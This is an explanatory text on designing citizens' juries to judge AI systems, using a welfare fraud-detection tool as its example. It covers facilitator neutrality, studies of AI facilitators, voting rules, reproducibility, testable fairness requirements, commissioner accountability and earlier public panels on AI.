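The usual way to get a facilitator with no stake in the verdict is to hire an outside contractor. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since the contractor's staff don't work for the vendor or the fraud department. But the contractor still depends on the commissioner for its fee and perhaps for its next job, and may follow instructions to limit the discussion, as the one in Brussels did. The contract should therefore guarantee full payment whatever the verdict and require the contractor to publish every instruction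 it receives about what jurors may discuss.

An oversight panel can catch a slanted slide or a missing witness, but it can also miss problems. Three people checked the materials for the Manchester and Coventry juries, yet the ICO later acknowledged that those materials may have overemphasised accuracy. If the organiser can't find panel members with no stake in the verdict, the panel should at least include people from both sides of the dispute. A panel that only reads documents beforehand also can't see what happens in the sessions. On the welfare jury, panel members should be able to drop in without notice, and jurors should be able to contact them without going through the facilitator.

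Having different people run and analyse the jury helps keep the facilitators' bias out of the report, though not out of the discussion. A facilitator who spent four days bringing jurors to an agreement will tend to remember the agreement. An analyst who wasn't there and works from transcripts and the jurors' own notes is more likely to notice that three people never accepted it. But an outsider can misread a joke or a silence, so the jurors should correct the draft before anyone publishes it.

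Using several facilitators limits the damage any one of them can do. Suppose one facilitator in four favours the tool and can shift opinion by 20 points, as at Yale. That person could move about five of the 24 votes if they ran the whole jury, but only about one if each facilitator took a table of six. Over four days, the facilitators can rotate so that every table has each of them for a day. Rotation can't correct a bias that all four share, though, and professional facilitators may well share one. Spada and Vreeland suggest that training in conflict resolution could make them prefer consensus, which would be a problem on a jury whose disagreements are worth reporting.

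Spada and Vreeland propose asking facilitators for their own views beforehand, assigning them to groups at random and, if the facilitators have a lot at stake, pairing those with opposing views. Their experiment didn't test any of these measures. Asking takes little effort, and an organiser who finds that all four facilitators would buy the tool can replace two of them. Pairing doubles the cost of facilitation, and two partisans may spend the session watching each other instead of the jurors. I would keep pairing for very bitter disputes.

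Scripts make facilitators consistent, so that one table doesn't get a warmer introduction to the tool than another. But scripted facilitators can still be biased, as the moderators at Yale were. A script is most useful when the organiser publishes it and the oversight panel has read it first. It can't cover unplanned moments, such as when a juror says something awkward and the facilitator has to respond within seconds.

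Recordings do cover those moments. The researchers in Magdeburg used video to measure who spoke, for how long and who interrupted, and found that women had spoken least. An analyst could also compare a recording with the flip charts to see which remarks were left off. However, claimants may say less if they think the office will hear them, so the organiser should keep the recordings, remove names from the transcripts and promise in writing that the office will never get the originals. Four tables talking for four six-hour days produce 96 hours of sound, so the oversight panel could listen to a few hours chosen at random, plus any session that a juror complained about.

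At no extra cost, organisers can tell jurors on the first morning that facilitators can influence a discussion and describe what that might look like. Spada and Vreeland recommend this because earlier research found that people resist persuasion better when they expect it. The warning might make some jurors suspicious of a good facilitator, but jurors would also know they could object to a facilitator's summary.

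### Jurors' ratings of bias

The Jefferson Center has asked jurors to judge its neutrality since 1981, and believes no other organisation has kept such a long and careful record. It usually reminds jurors that it aims for its staff and volunteers to run the project "in an unbiased way", then asks how satisfied they are with this.

The centre has published full results for 37 projects up to 2019, including one that it didn't run. In the median project, 75% of jurors were very satisfied, and in 29 of the 37 nobody was dissatisfied. The best result was in the Forest of Dean in 2018, where every juror was very satisfied. The lowest share of very satisfied jurors was 22%, on a Minnesota jury about property tax in 1999, though another 50% were satisfied. A 1995 jury on traffic congestion had the highest share of dissatisfied jurors, at 12.5%. Only one project, a community panel in 2019, had anyone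 very dissatisfied (6%).

The centre deserves credit for publishing its bad results with the good ones. A commissioner who reports only that "jurors found the process fair" should release the same breakdown. The list does not include the Manchester and Coventry juries, so readers can't tell from it how jurors rated the centre on those two AI cases.

Ratings like these can detect open favouritism but will miss subtler problems. Jurors can't object to the omission of a question they never thought of or a witness they never heard about, and they have no second jury to compare with their own. The rating question covers the staff and volunteers as a whole, so a high score could hide a bad facilitator at one table. Its wording also reminds jurors of the organisers' good intentions just before asking for a rating, and after several days together many will want to be kind. Jurors who left early may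 not be included in the ratings.

Averages can also hide who was unhappy. Two dissatisfied jurors on a jury of 18 are only 11%, but if they were the only two claimants, their dissatisfaction is the most important result of the survey. The organiser should ask jurors for their view of the tool on the first morning, then check whether the ratings differ between supporters and opponents, and between claimants and others.

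The organiser could also ask jurors more specific questions at the end of each day, such as whether they wanted to say something and couldn't, whether the flip chart was accurate, and which way they think the facilitator would vote. If most of the jury gives the same answer to the last question, the facilitator has probably revealed an opinion. Jurors should also have room to add comments, like the one that exposed the restriction in Brussels.

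### Whether disclosure should replace neutrality

Kennedy, Steedman and Jones think that pursuing neutrality is a mistake. Their evidence comes from their own one-day jury. Kennedy and Jones were the witnesses, Steedman facilitated, and all three analysed the results. Afterwards, they traced how their choices had influenced the jury's criteria for trustworthy data systems.

Kennedy described five benefits and five risks of such systems. The last risk was that people defer to data-driven systems because they seem objective. Jurors spent most of the question time on this risk. They then added six criteria to their list, four of them directly related to it, including one that data should inform decisions but not make them. When jurors ranked all 17 criteria before lunch, none of the new ones made the top five, but by the end of the day the need for "human fail-safes" was fifth on the final list.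 Kennedy and colleagues had not seen this public preference in earlier research. They conclude that including this risk among the ten topics helped put fail-safes on the list.

Jurors often made long statements or thought aloud, and Steedman condensed what they said into a phrase for the jury's list of criteria. She tried not to add meaning of her own, but accepts that she influenced how the criteria were worded.

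Kennedy and colleagues argue that expertise is never neutral and that every method helps to create the opinions it is meant to discover. They reject the idea that careful recruitment and facilitation can minimise these effects, and want researchers to be open about who they are and how they might have influenced the result. They published their slides and notes, and describe themselves in the paper as white, middle-class professional women.

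No jury is free of influence, and the account of how one slide became a criterion is more informative than a bare claim of neutrality. But influence comes in degrees. At Yale, participants voted differently when moderators gave their opinions than when they didn't, so holding back is worthwhile even though no moderator is perfectly neutral.

Disclosure is also a limited remedy because it usually comes in the final report, when it can help readers but not the jurors. Even then, readers can't tell from a facilitator's class or profession which way the verdict moved, or by how much. A more useful disclosure would include who paid the facilitators, how each would have answered the charge before the jury began, and which questions they ruled out.

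The two approaches are compatible, and Kennedy and colleagues partly combined them by disclosing their role and aiming for balance. The larger lesson of their jury for a welfare office is that the same team should not choose the evidence, run the discussion and write up the verdict when the office is deciding whether to investigate people's benefits, though three researchers exploring a method on a small budget can reasonably do all of this themselves.

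### AI facilitators

Software might solve the problem, since it has no savings target to meet or next contract to win. Interest in the idea grew after researchers at Google DeepMind presented the "Habermas Machine" in 2024, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. Each member of a group writes down an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system offers the one likely to win the broadest support. Members then criticise it, and the system produces a revised version.

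*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that tests of an AI mediator took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 people in Britain. About 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The tests showed that a model can draft an acceptable statement, but the system didn't have to chair a live discussion or manage a participant who wouldn't stop talking.

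The AI mediator was also not neutral in every sense. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains, its first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minorities more than their share. On a jury with eight claimants out of 24, the claimants' objections could therefore get more than a third of the weight. Many people would welcome this, but it is a choice about whose views count for more, and the jurors should know that someone has made it.

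Critics also object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of target, training data and method of combining opinions builds in a view of what discussion is for. This is a reasonable criticism of using such a system for a fairness jury, because a statement that everyone can accept may leave out the choice between equal false positive rates and equal precision.

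More recent experiments have had AI take part in live discussions by text. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator organised what people said but made no recommendations. Participants valued this but found the AI more distracting than a human facilitator. Its messages were much longer, and it sent them throughout a ten-minute discussion.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested neutrality most directly, in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They asked 879 people, in groups of three, to discuss how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of their two studies, groups talked for five minutes with an AI that mainly summarised, an AI that asked questions when the discussion seemed to be going wrong, or no facilitator. Neither AI was told to favour any charity, but the Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the summariser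 than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points less with the questioner.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. The AI often repeated the divisions that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which made one person's odd suggestion look like a serious starting point. A human facilitator who writes every proposal on a flip chart could have the same effect. The researchers hadn't planned to look for these shifts, and with nine charities to check, a few could have appeared by chance, but the result for the women's fund is probably too strong to be one of them.

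Most participants preferred having the AI, many because they thought it made sure that everyone was heard. But speaking turns were about as unequal as before, and people took slightly fewer of them. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI steered the result. This is further evidence against relying on jurors' ratings to judge a facilitator, whether it is a person or a program. The study had no human facilitators, so it can't show whether they would have steered more than the AI did. It also used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

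An AI facilitator can still improve a discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task with one correct answer. To find it, group members had to combine facts that each held privately. The AI, which did not have the answer, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 when the AI wrote to the whole group and 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member privately.

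Jurors also have different information. One knows how the office treats late forms and another understands statistics, so a reminder to hear from everyone could help them. But the experiment tested accuracy, and the question of which error is worse has no established correct answer to test against. Groups with AI also agreed more often, which is an advantage when there is a right answer, but on a question of values it may mean that someone gave in. Private messages would be another problem for a jury, because the other members couldn't see whether the AI was pushing one person harder than the rest.

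Jurors may also not accept an AI facilitator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that some groups are much less willing to take part when AI mediates. Claimants who have come to judge an algorithm may not want AI to run the meeting.

For now, the safest way to use AI on a fairness jury is probably to have it draft summaries that the jurors correct, while a person runs the discussion and the organiser keeps every draft. The organiser can test the software beforehand by giving it the same practice transcript twice, swapping the speakers' descriptions the second time so that the claimant's words are attributed to the accountant. If the second summary gives those words more space or puts them first, the software is not treating people equally.

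## Reaching a verdict and getting an answer from the developer

After questioning the last witness, the jurors on the welfare tool have to turn several days of argument into a verdict the office can act on. The organiser should reserve at least a full day for this, because if the jurors run out of time, somebody else will end up writing the verdict.

### From small groups to the jurors' report

Drafting starts in small groups. Four tables of six might each take one part of the charge and write two or three recommendations, with reasons. In Manchester and Coventry, according to van der Veer and colleagues, groups listed the advantages and disadvantages of each AI system on flip charts, and every juror then marked the ones they thought most important. The marks help distinguish points with wide support from those that one juror keeps repeating.

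The table groups then exchange drafts, merge any that overlap and look for conflicts. Under Involve's *Collective decision making*, part of a set of standards for citizens' assemblies in Britain, members should consider all the key trade-offs and make their recommendations consistent with each other. The Brussels principles would not have met this standard because they conflicted over how much data to collect.

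Jurors then vote on each recommendation by secret ballot. With a show of hands, a claimant might follow the others at the table or worry about an official watching from the back of the room. Jurors should vote on recommendations one at a time, because a single vote on the whole list would force anyone who objects to one item to accept it or reject everything.

The organiser should announce the threshold for adopting a recommendation before drafting begins. newDemocracy recommends 80%, to discourage jurors from treating the decision as a contest between two parties. A high threshold also gives claimants some protection when they are a minority of the jury. If eight of 24 jurors are claimants, the other 16 could pass a recommendation by a simple majority or a two-thirds vote without any claimant's support. At 80%, they would need 20 votes, including at least four from claimants.

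But a high threshold favours whatever happens if the jury can't agree. If 19 of the 24 jurors want the office to stop using the tool, their recommendation falls one vote short of 80% and the office can carry on. The organiser could instead require 80% support for using the tool, but this would favour the caseworkers' present method, which has errors of its own. Jurors should know the rule in advance, and the report should give the vote count for every recommendation, including those that failed.

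Jurors who lose a vote should have time to write a minority statement for the report. Under Involve's standard, the report should include one where relevant. In some of the formats the OECD has compared, jurors can also use the statement to raise concerns about how the organisers ran the process. The office can see from a vote of 20 to 4 that four people disagreed, but not why. Those four could explain in half a page that they have lived through an investigation and think the others underestimate what it does to a family.

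Hearing the reasons on each side may also help the losers accept the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) presented 181 online workers with decisions that went against their views on subjects such as the minimum wage. Some participants first explored a display where they could hear other people describe the experiences behind their opinions. These participants considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more than the others did, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed. The decisions in the study had no real consequences. People can also accept an unfair decision, so a commissioner shouldn't treat acceptance as proof of a good verdict.

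Finally, the jurors write the report themselves. In 2013, 43 people in Sydney wrote a report on the city's nightlife for the state premier and the lord mayor. According to newDemocracy, they wrote all of it and nobody edited it. A report like this may be clumsy, but the commissioner can't quietly soften it. The Manchester and Coventry juries also wrote their own reports. Van der Veer and colleagues analysed the jurors' reasons separately and found themes that closely matched those reports. They acknowledge that they never asked the jurors to check the analysis. Readers who have both should start with the jurors' report. If a recommendation needs technical detail, an analyst can add a note beside it.

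### Consensus or a vote

newDemocracy's *The Role of Voting* (2019) argues against making a vote the final test of a jury's work. Voting encourages people to think in terms of yes or no, when they should be working out what they can live with and what they would give up in return. newDemocracy doesn't want to ban votes, but says that its juries rarely need them and are often unanimous.

Unanimity is hard to interpret. It may mean that the arguments persuaded everyone, that the last objectors gave in to end the session, or that the wording became too vague to oppose, as in "The tool should be fair." When Luo and colleagues asked three teams to choose a fairness measure unanimously, every team reached agreement by keeping more than one.

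A vote can also mislead if it records only first choices, because a jury may look deadlocked when its members would accept a compromise. On the recruitment case, the 18 Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems. Those who chose the most explainable system and those who chose the most accurate one might all have accepted the system in between, but the published votes don't show whether they would have. Asking jurors to rate each option from "strongly support" to "can't accept" would show whether a compromise existed.

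Some panels don't try to reach a verdict. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 people spend four or five days studying an upcoming ballot measure. They write a statement with the most important facts and the best arguments on each side, and the state prints it in the official voters' pamphlet. This works well when somebody else will make the decision and wants to understand it. But a welfare office that has to set a threshold for its tool needs to know which error the jurors would rather accept.

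A fairness jury would probably do best to discuss the options as if everyone had to agree, then vote in secret and publish the counts. Discussing them this way makes jurors look for terms that others could accept, and the secret vote shows whether the others do accept them.

### Whether fluent jurors sway the rest

Critics of deliberation have long argued that it favours people who are used to formal argument, who are more often men, white or well educated, and that others will defer to them. If so, eight claimants on a jury might still have little influence.

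The transcripts of a large online discussion allow a test. In May 2021, 664 young American adults took part in Shaping Our Future, a two-day event on electoral reform, climate policy and economic inequality. They talked in groups of about ten, moderated by software, and gave their opinions privately before and after. Researchers measured how long each person spoke and used language analysis to count remarks for or against a proposal and to score how formally each person spoke.

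Advantaged participants talked more. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, while white participants spoke 22% and 27% longer than others, respectively. People who already had a degree also spoke longer than those still studying for a first one. But gender, race and education explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in speaking time.

Talking more didn't reliably change other people's opinions. The researchers checked whether each group's average opinion on each topic moved towards the view that its advantaged members had held at the start. This happened between 48% and 58% of the time, depending on how they defined advantage, and chance alone would give roughly half. Others moved towards the opinions of the most fluent quarter of their group on ranked-choice voting and away from them on one climate proposal, with no clear overall effect on the other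 six topics. Participants with less education gave way more on a minimum income and a wealth tax, but less on funding for a climate corps.

This is good news for organisers, but it isn't conclusive, because most participants were students, the sample wasn't representative, and nobody had to write anything together. On a jury, a fluent member can influence the text by drafting it, without changing anyone's private opinion. Evidence from legal juries is less reassuring. Karpowitz and colleagues reported in 2024 that jurors of colour changed their opinions more often than white jurors, and that this altered verdicts.

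If organisers asked jurors for their view of the tool on the first morning, they can ask again privately after the final vote to check whether some jurors gave in to others. In a jury of 24 that includes eight claimants, if six claimants changed their minds and only one other juror did, the claimants may have learned something new or may have given in. Their written reasons should help to show which. Each table can also have a different person write down each recommendation.

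### Whether another jury would agree

The juries in Manchester and Coventry, which followed the same programme, are a rare chance to see whether a verdict repeats. Recruitment was the one case on which they clearly differed:

| | System A (explicit rules) | System B (random forest) | System C (deep learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coventry | 1 | 14 | 3 |

The usual test for a difference like this is Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often the 20 votes for System B would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6 if chance alone decided which jury they came from. This would happen about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02), which many researchers would take as evidence of a real difference between the juries.

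But the test treats the jurors as 36 independent people, and they weren't. The 18 jurors in each city had talked to each other for days, and one persuasive remark in Coventry could have moved several votes at once. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If *n* people sit in groups of *m*, and the votes within a group have a correlation of *r*, the effective sample size is

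*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With two juries of 18, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between votes within a jury reduces the effective sample from 36 to about 13. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about 4, and if each jury always voted together, it would be 2. Nobody knows the true correlation for these juries, but the evidence is probably closer to two observations than to 36. Two observations aren't enough to tell whether people in Coventry think differently about recruitment or whether any two juries might differ this much.

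Recruitment also stands out partly because it was the most uneven of four cases. If each case had a 2% chance of producing such a gap by luck, the chance of at least one such gap would be about 8%.

These two juries shared witnesses, materials and facilitators, so they had more in common than most pairs of juries would. *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), from CAST, a British centre for research on climate change and society, concludes that an assembly's recommendations depend heavily on its design, including whether members vote and which options they see. Two organisers could therefore get different verdicts from juries in the same city.

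Anyone quoting a single jury should say "14 of 18 jurors in Coventry", not "78% of the public". They should also give the jurors' reasons, so that readers can assess them. A result deserves more confidence when two juries reach it, as when large majorities in both cities favoured the most accurate system in the medical cases. If a decision is expensive or hard to reverse, the commissioner should pay for a second jury. If the two juries disagree, the commissioner should treat the question as open rather than choose the verdict it prefers.

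### Turning a recommendation into a requirement

Juries often recommend something like "the system must avoid bias". No engineer can test this, and a vendor can claim to have done it already. To make it testable, the jurors have to decide what they mean by bias, and an analyst then helps them choose a measure, a limit, someone responsible for meeting it and a deadline.

| | For the welfare tool |
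|---|---|
| Recommendation | The system must avoid bias |
| Meaning | Blameless applicants in both groups should run the same risk of investigation |
| Measure | The false positive rate in each group |
| Limit | A gap of no more than two percentage points, measured over at least 5,000 applications from each group |
| Owner | The head of the benefits service, who has the power to switch the tool off |
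| Date | First results by 30 June 2027, then every six months |
| If the tool fails | The office stops using it within five working days and restarts only after it passes a new test |

The jurors should set the limit, because it determines how much inequality is acceptable. The analyst can explain its practical effect. For example, a two-point gap means 18 more needless investigations among 900 blameless applicants. The analyst should choose the sample size. If the true rate is 10% in both groups, a test with 1,000 applicants in each group would show a gap of more than two points by chance about one time in six. With 5,000 in each group, this would happen about once in 500 tests. The office will also need its random check of unflagged applications to measure these rates.

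Jurors should learn what the requirement doesn't cover before they approve it. The tool in the running example would meet the requirement, even though its flags are much less reliable in the second group. Jurors who find this unacceptable need to add a second requirement and say which one matters more if the tool can't meet both.

*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* proposes a similar method for whole projects, called an assurance case. The project team sets a goal such as fairness, works out which properties the system needs to meet it, gives the system those properties, and collects evidence that it has them. A jury's requirements would fit easily into such a document, where an auditor could check them later.

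### Binding the commissioner

A promise to respond is the minimum. newDemocracy considers it better for the commissioner to promise a trial of the recommendations, and best to agree to implement them. In one format the OECD compares, recommendations that reach an agreed threshold are supposed to be binding. Few offices would accept this for a system that must also stay within a budget and comply with the law, but they can still limit their own discretion in three ways.

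The cheapest way to get an answer is to ask the office for a written reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, perhaps eight weeks after the verdict. A general letter of thanks makes it easy to skip the awkward points. Each reply should say whether the office accepts the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and why. If the office accepts it, the reply should also name the person responsible and give a deadline.

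Setting conditions that must be met before deployment is stronger. The office can write into its contract that the vendor gets no final payment, and the tool handles no live cases, until the office has published its reply and the tool has passed the tests the office accepted. The contract has to include this clause from the start, since a vendor has little reason to agree to it later.

The office can also invite the jurors back, say six months after launch. The jurors would see the error rates, ask what happened to their recommendations and publish a short comment. The organiser should book and pay for this meeting along with the rest of the jury process, so that the office can't cancel it if the results are embarrassing.

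The Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) shows how public review could be a condition of access to data. The institute designed the process for a proposed National Medical Imaging Platform, a database of medical images that researchers and companies could use to build or test AI. Before getting the images, a team would have to assess how its project might affect people, then present it at a workshop of patients and members of the public.

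Each workshop would bring together 8 to 12 paid panel members reflecting the range of people the system might affect. After a separate two-hour induction, they would meet for three hours. The developers would have 20 minutes to explain their system in plain English and 20 to answer questions. The panel would then spend 45 to 60 minutes discussing who might benefit and who might suffer if the system failed, while the developers listened and spoke only if the facilitator needed a fact. A specialist in technology and society, whom the guide calls a "critical friend", would help the panel explore the possible effects.

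The developers would then revise their assessment, and the panel would review the changes. A rapporteur from the health service would write an account of the workshop, which panel members would check. The assessment and the account would both go to the committee that decides who gets the data. Sending both is the best part of the design, because developers couldn't leave out a serious objection without the committee finding out. The committee could also refuse something the developers wanted, which participants in a company's own session can't do. The guide estimates that the whole exercise would take about 15 hours of work, only six of them for the developers, and suggests revisiting the assessment after two years or when the system changes significantly.

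The design has some weaknesses. The committee doesn't have to answer the panel's points. The facilitator may be a researcher from the company that wants the data. Three hours is a short time to learn about a medical system. The health service would publish assessments only for successful applications, so outsiders would rarely learn about a project that a panel had helped to stop. The NHS AI Lab, which was to run the workshops, lasted from 2019 to 2024, according to *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*. There seem to be no published results from the workshops.

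The law does little to fill these gaps. Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations planning a high-risk use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate", but they don't have to convene a panel or reply. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but only encourages them to involve the people affected. A welfare office could therefore comply with both laws without meeting a claimant. National rules may go further, so the office should take legal advice on them.

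### The charge of participation-washing

A stronger legal duty might not solve the problem, because people can comply with it in form only. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, and that these can become performances in which the experts ignore what residents tell them. The paper warns that AI developers could fall into the same habit, which it calls participation-washing.

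*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people improve a system with their data or labour, often without pay or without knowing it, as when they identify traffic lights to prove they aren't robots. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views during short projects. Participation as justice means long partnerships that benefit both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares these categories to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks processes by how much power they give to citizens. Even a well-run citizens' jury is only consultation by these definitions, while a standing panel with real influence would come closer to justice.

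Sloane and colleagues also raise a problem particular to software, which is that a company may consult people in one place and then sell the product everywhere. If the welfare tool's vendor offers it to a second city, the first city's jury can't vouch for it there, because the applicants, the base rates and the consequences of a flag may all be different.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, criticise weak consultation and consultation that uses participants' views to support aims others have already chosen. They also argue that participation organised by companies can't replace democratic politics, especially when the state uses force to uphold the law. This applies directly to benefit investigations. A jury can advise the city on whom to investigate, but elected councillors should make the decision and answer for it.

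They respond to these dangers by arguing for better participation rather than none. Without participation, they say, projects depend on technical experts and elites, and leave out what affected people know. They add that benefits such as confidence and new skills develop slowly and are hard to measure, so a consultation that looks wasteful may still be worthwhile. Six of the seven authors worked for Google or DeepMind, which could benefit from this conclusion, though the authors also criticise the industry's influence. Their first point is convincing, because cancelling the jury would leave the decision with the vendor and the office. The second is risky, because a company could use it to defend a consultation that changed nothing.

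Another response is to make someone responsible for addressing the imbalance of power. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examines the "brokers" who stand between data scientists and participants. A jury's independent organiser can do this job if its contract lets it publish the commissioner's instructions and object to them.

Outsiders can't see a commissioner's motives, but they can look for warning signs:

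- The charge asks whether to buy the system, but the commissioner signed the contract before the jury met.
- The report gives no vote counts or dissenting opinions, and nothing in it sounds as though a juror wrote it.
- The commissioner publicised the jury widely but never published a reply.
- The reply accepts only what the project team had already planned to do.
- Nobody can name anything in the system, or in the rules for using it, that changed afterwards.
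- The commissioner cites the verdict in support of a version or a location that the jurors never considered.

One of these signs could have an innocent explanation, such as the jury having approved the system as it was, but several together are hard to excuse. Rejecting recommendations is not a warning sign in itself, because an office that rejects half of them and publishes its reasons has taken the jury more seriously than one that accepts them all "in principle". A quick test is to pick one accepted recommendation and ask who is responsible for it, when it is due and what the latest figures are.

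## What panels have been asked to judge

A panel can judge a general policy, a class of systems such as facial recognition, an imagined system, or tools that an organisation already uses. The table groups eight panels in that order.

| Year | Commissioner | Size | Length | What the panel judged | Main conclusion on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | RSA, with money from DeepMind | 25 to 29 | 4 days | General policy: automated decisions | Prevent bias and evaluate systems independently |
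| 2019 | University and BBC researchers | 12 | 1 day | General policy: data-driven systems | Keep human "fail-safes" |
| 2023 | Connected by Data, with charitable funders | 11 | 4 days | General policy: AI | Leave nobody behind as work changes |
| 2020 | Ada Lovelace Institute | 50 | 60 hours over 9 months | Class: biometric technologies | Prevent bias and let people refuse |
| 2023 | Australian university researchers | 30 | 18 days, mostly online | Class: AI for finding disease | Give everyone access and use representative data |
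| 2019 | ICO and a Manchester research centre | 36, in two juries | 5 days each | Imagined: AI in four settings | Bias is a bigger worry in hiring and criminal justice than in medicine |
| Reported 2026 | Brussels research project | 20 chosen, 9 at the last session | 3 days | Imagined: AI for rationing electricity | Favour disadvantaged people |
| 2026 | Snohomish County Council, with foundation money | 40 recruited, 29 at the end | 3 weekends | In use: a county's AI tools | Have a person check harmful results, and allow appeals |

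Even the Snohomish panel wrote rules for all the AI that its county was using or might buy, rather than judging one particular tool.

### Rules for AI in general

The RSA jury's charge covered every kind of automated decision. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) compare that jury with their own in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* They report that the RSA jurors stressed the need to avoid bias and asked for clear responsibility, independent evaluation and regular audits. These demands are sensible, but they wouldn't settle a dispute about a particular tool. The welfare office could hire an independent auditor, publish all the findings, and still not know whether to equalise false positive rates or precision.

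The People's Panel on AI had an even looser task. In late 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the firm Milltown Partners ran a parallel event, the AI Fringe, for people from industry, universities and civil society. Connected by Data organised the panel and brought 11 people chosen by lottery to London for four days. They attended Fringe sessions, questioned expert witnesses and presented seven recommendations at the end of the week. The project took six weeks from design to delivery. Henrietta Hopkins, whose company ran the discussions, had worried that this was too fast, but later concluded that the intensity had helped members trust each other.

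One recommendation called for a safe transition for workers, and a listener praised it for going into specifics such as training and taxes. This kind of fairness concerns who gains and who loses when organisations adopt AI, and has little to do with error rates. A hiring tool could treat every applicant equally and still put half the recruiters out of work, and an audit of its errors would not detect those job losses.

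Connected by Data argues that the panel proved the public can understand AI quickly and at fairly low cost. Much of its evidence is praise from people who chose to attend the panel's final session, and they were probably a friendly audience. The independent evaluation that the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for is a better place to start when deciding how much weight the panel deserves. But the institute was not a complete outsider, because one of its associate directors was on the panel's advisory group. The panel also had only 11 seats, and a simple lottery for that many seats would have a 57% chance of missing a group that makes up 5% of the population.

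### Facial recognition and other biometrics

The Citizens' Biometrics Council had a narrower subject and more time. Its members discussed what "is or isn't OK" in the use of technologies that identify people by their faces, voices or other physical traits. According to Carter and colleagues, the members reached much the same conclusions on bias and oversight as the RSA's jury. They also wanted people to be able to decline biometric technologies.

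An option to decline works well in places like airports, where a traveller whom the face scanner keeps rejecting can show a passport to an officer instead. Someone walking past a police camera has no such choice, and may never learn that the software mistook them for a suspect. The only way to find bias in that software is to test its error rate for each group, so the council's call for independent evaluation matters more there.

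Opting out can also hide bias. If the airport scanner fails more often for some groups and people in those groups stop using it, its recorded error rate will fall even though the software is no better. An organisation that lets people refuse should therefore record who refuses and test the system on volunteers from the same groups.

### Finding disease in Australia

The Australian jury of 2023 is the best documented of the panels that judged a class of systems. According to Carter and colleagues, no earlier panel with national representation had considered AI in health care. The Sortition Foundation posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households, and 109 eligible people volunteered, a response rate of 1.8%. It selected 30 of them to match the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Each juror received 1,015 Australian dollars plus travel, and the organisers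 lent computers to those who needed them. The jurors studied the subject online for 15 days, then met in Sydney for three. Two missed the Sydney meeting because of illness, so 28 took part in the final decisions.

The jury's charge was to decide in what circumstances, "if any", Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The last of four supporting questions was what to do about "the potential for algorithmic bias and unfair outcomes". The invitation letter, which Carter, Aquino and Carolan (2024) reproduce in *Supplementary methods and results*, had already warned that AI often works well for people who already get plenty of health care and fails those who miss out. Because both the letter and the charge brought up fairness, the jury is poor evidence that people raise it unprompted. It is still good evidence of what they propose when asked about it.

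Four experts each made a video of 10 to 15 minutes. The topics were AI, how doctors now screen for disease, the benefits of medical AI, and its risks. Each expert reviewed the other three drafts. Jurors sent in questions, and after ten days they listed what they still didn't know so that the researchers could look for answers. The experts were also co-authors of the published study, and its lead author was the main facilitator, so the same team supplied the evidence, ran the discussion and reported the result. The jurors wrote the recommendations themselves, though, and the study prints them almost word for word.

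At least 24 jurors supported each of the 15 recommendations. All but two were unanimous, and both exceptions concerned fairness. One was that access to AI in health care must be a universal right of all Australians. Two jurors worried about extending this right beyond citizens and residents. The other was that training data must "strive to be adequately representative" of the country's diversity. One juror objected to making mixed datasets compulsory, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority better.

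That juror had a good point. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are about 3.2% of the Australian population. If a developer trained a tool on 10,000 scans that matched the population, only about 320 would come from this group, and if 1% of those showed the disease, the tool would have about three examples of it in the group to learn from. Giving a small group more than its share of the data can help that group, just as extra seats on a jury can help claimants.

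The recommendation on access has a gap too, because a patient can have access to a tool that works badly for people like them. The jury partly dealt with this by requiring AI to perform at least as well as current health care before a regulator approves it. But a tool could meet that standard on average and still do worse than a doctor for one group, so the recommendation would be much stronger if it applied the standard to each patient group.

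Some of the vagueness came from the process. The jurors had studied only diagnosis and screening, through four case studies, but the lead facilitator supported their wish to make recommendations about health care AI in general. Carter and colleagues say that the jurors needed more time to word their recommendations and that a less open charge might have helped. They also report that some reviewers questioned how far to trust a single jury, and reply that organisers with a fixed budget have to choose between repeating a process and running it in depth.

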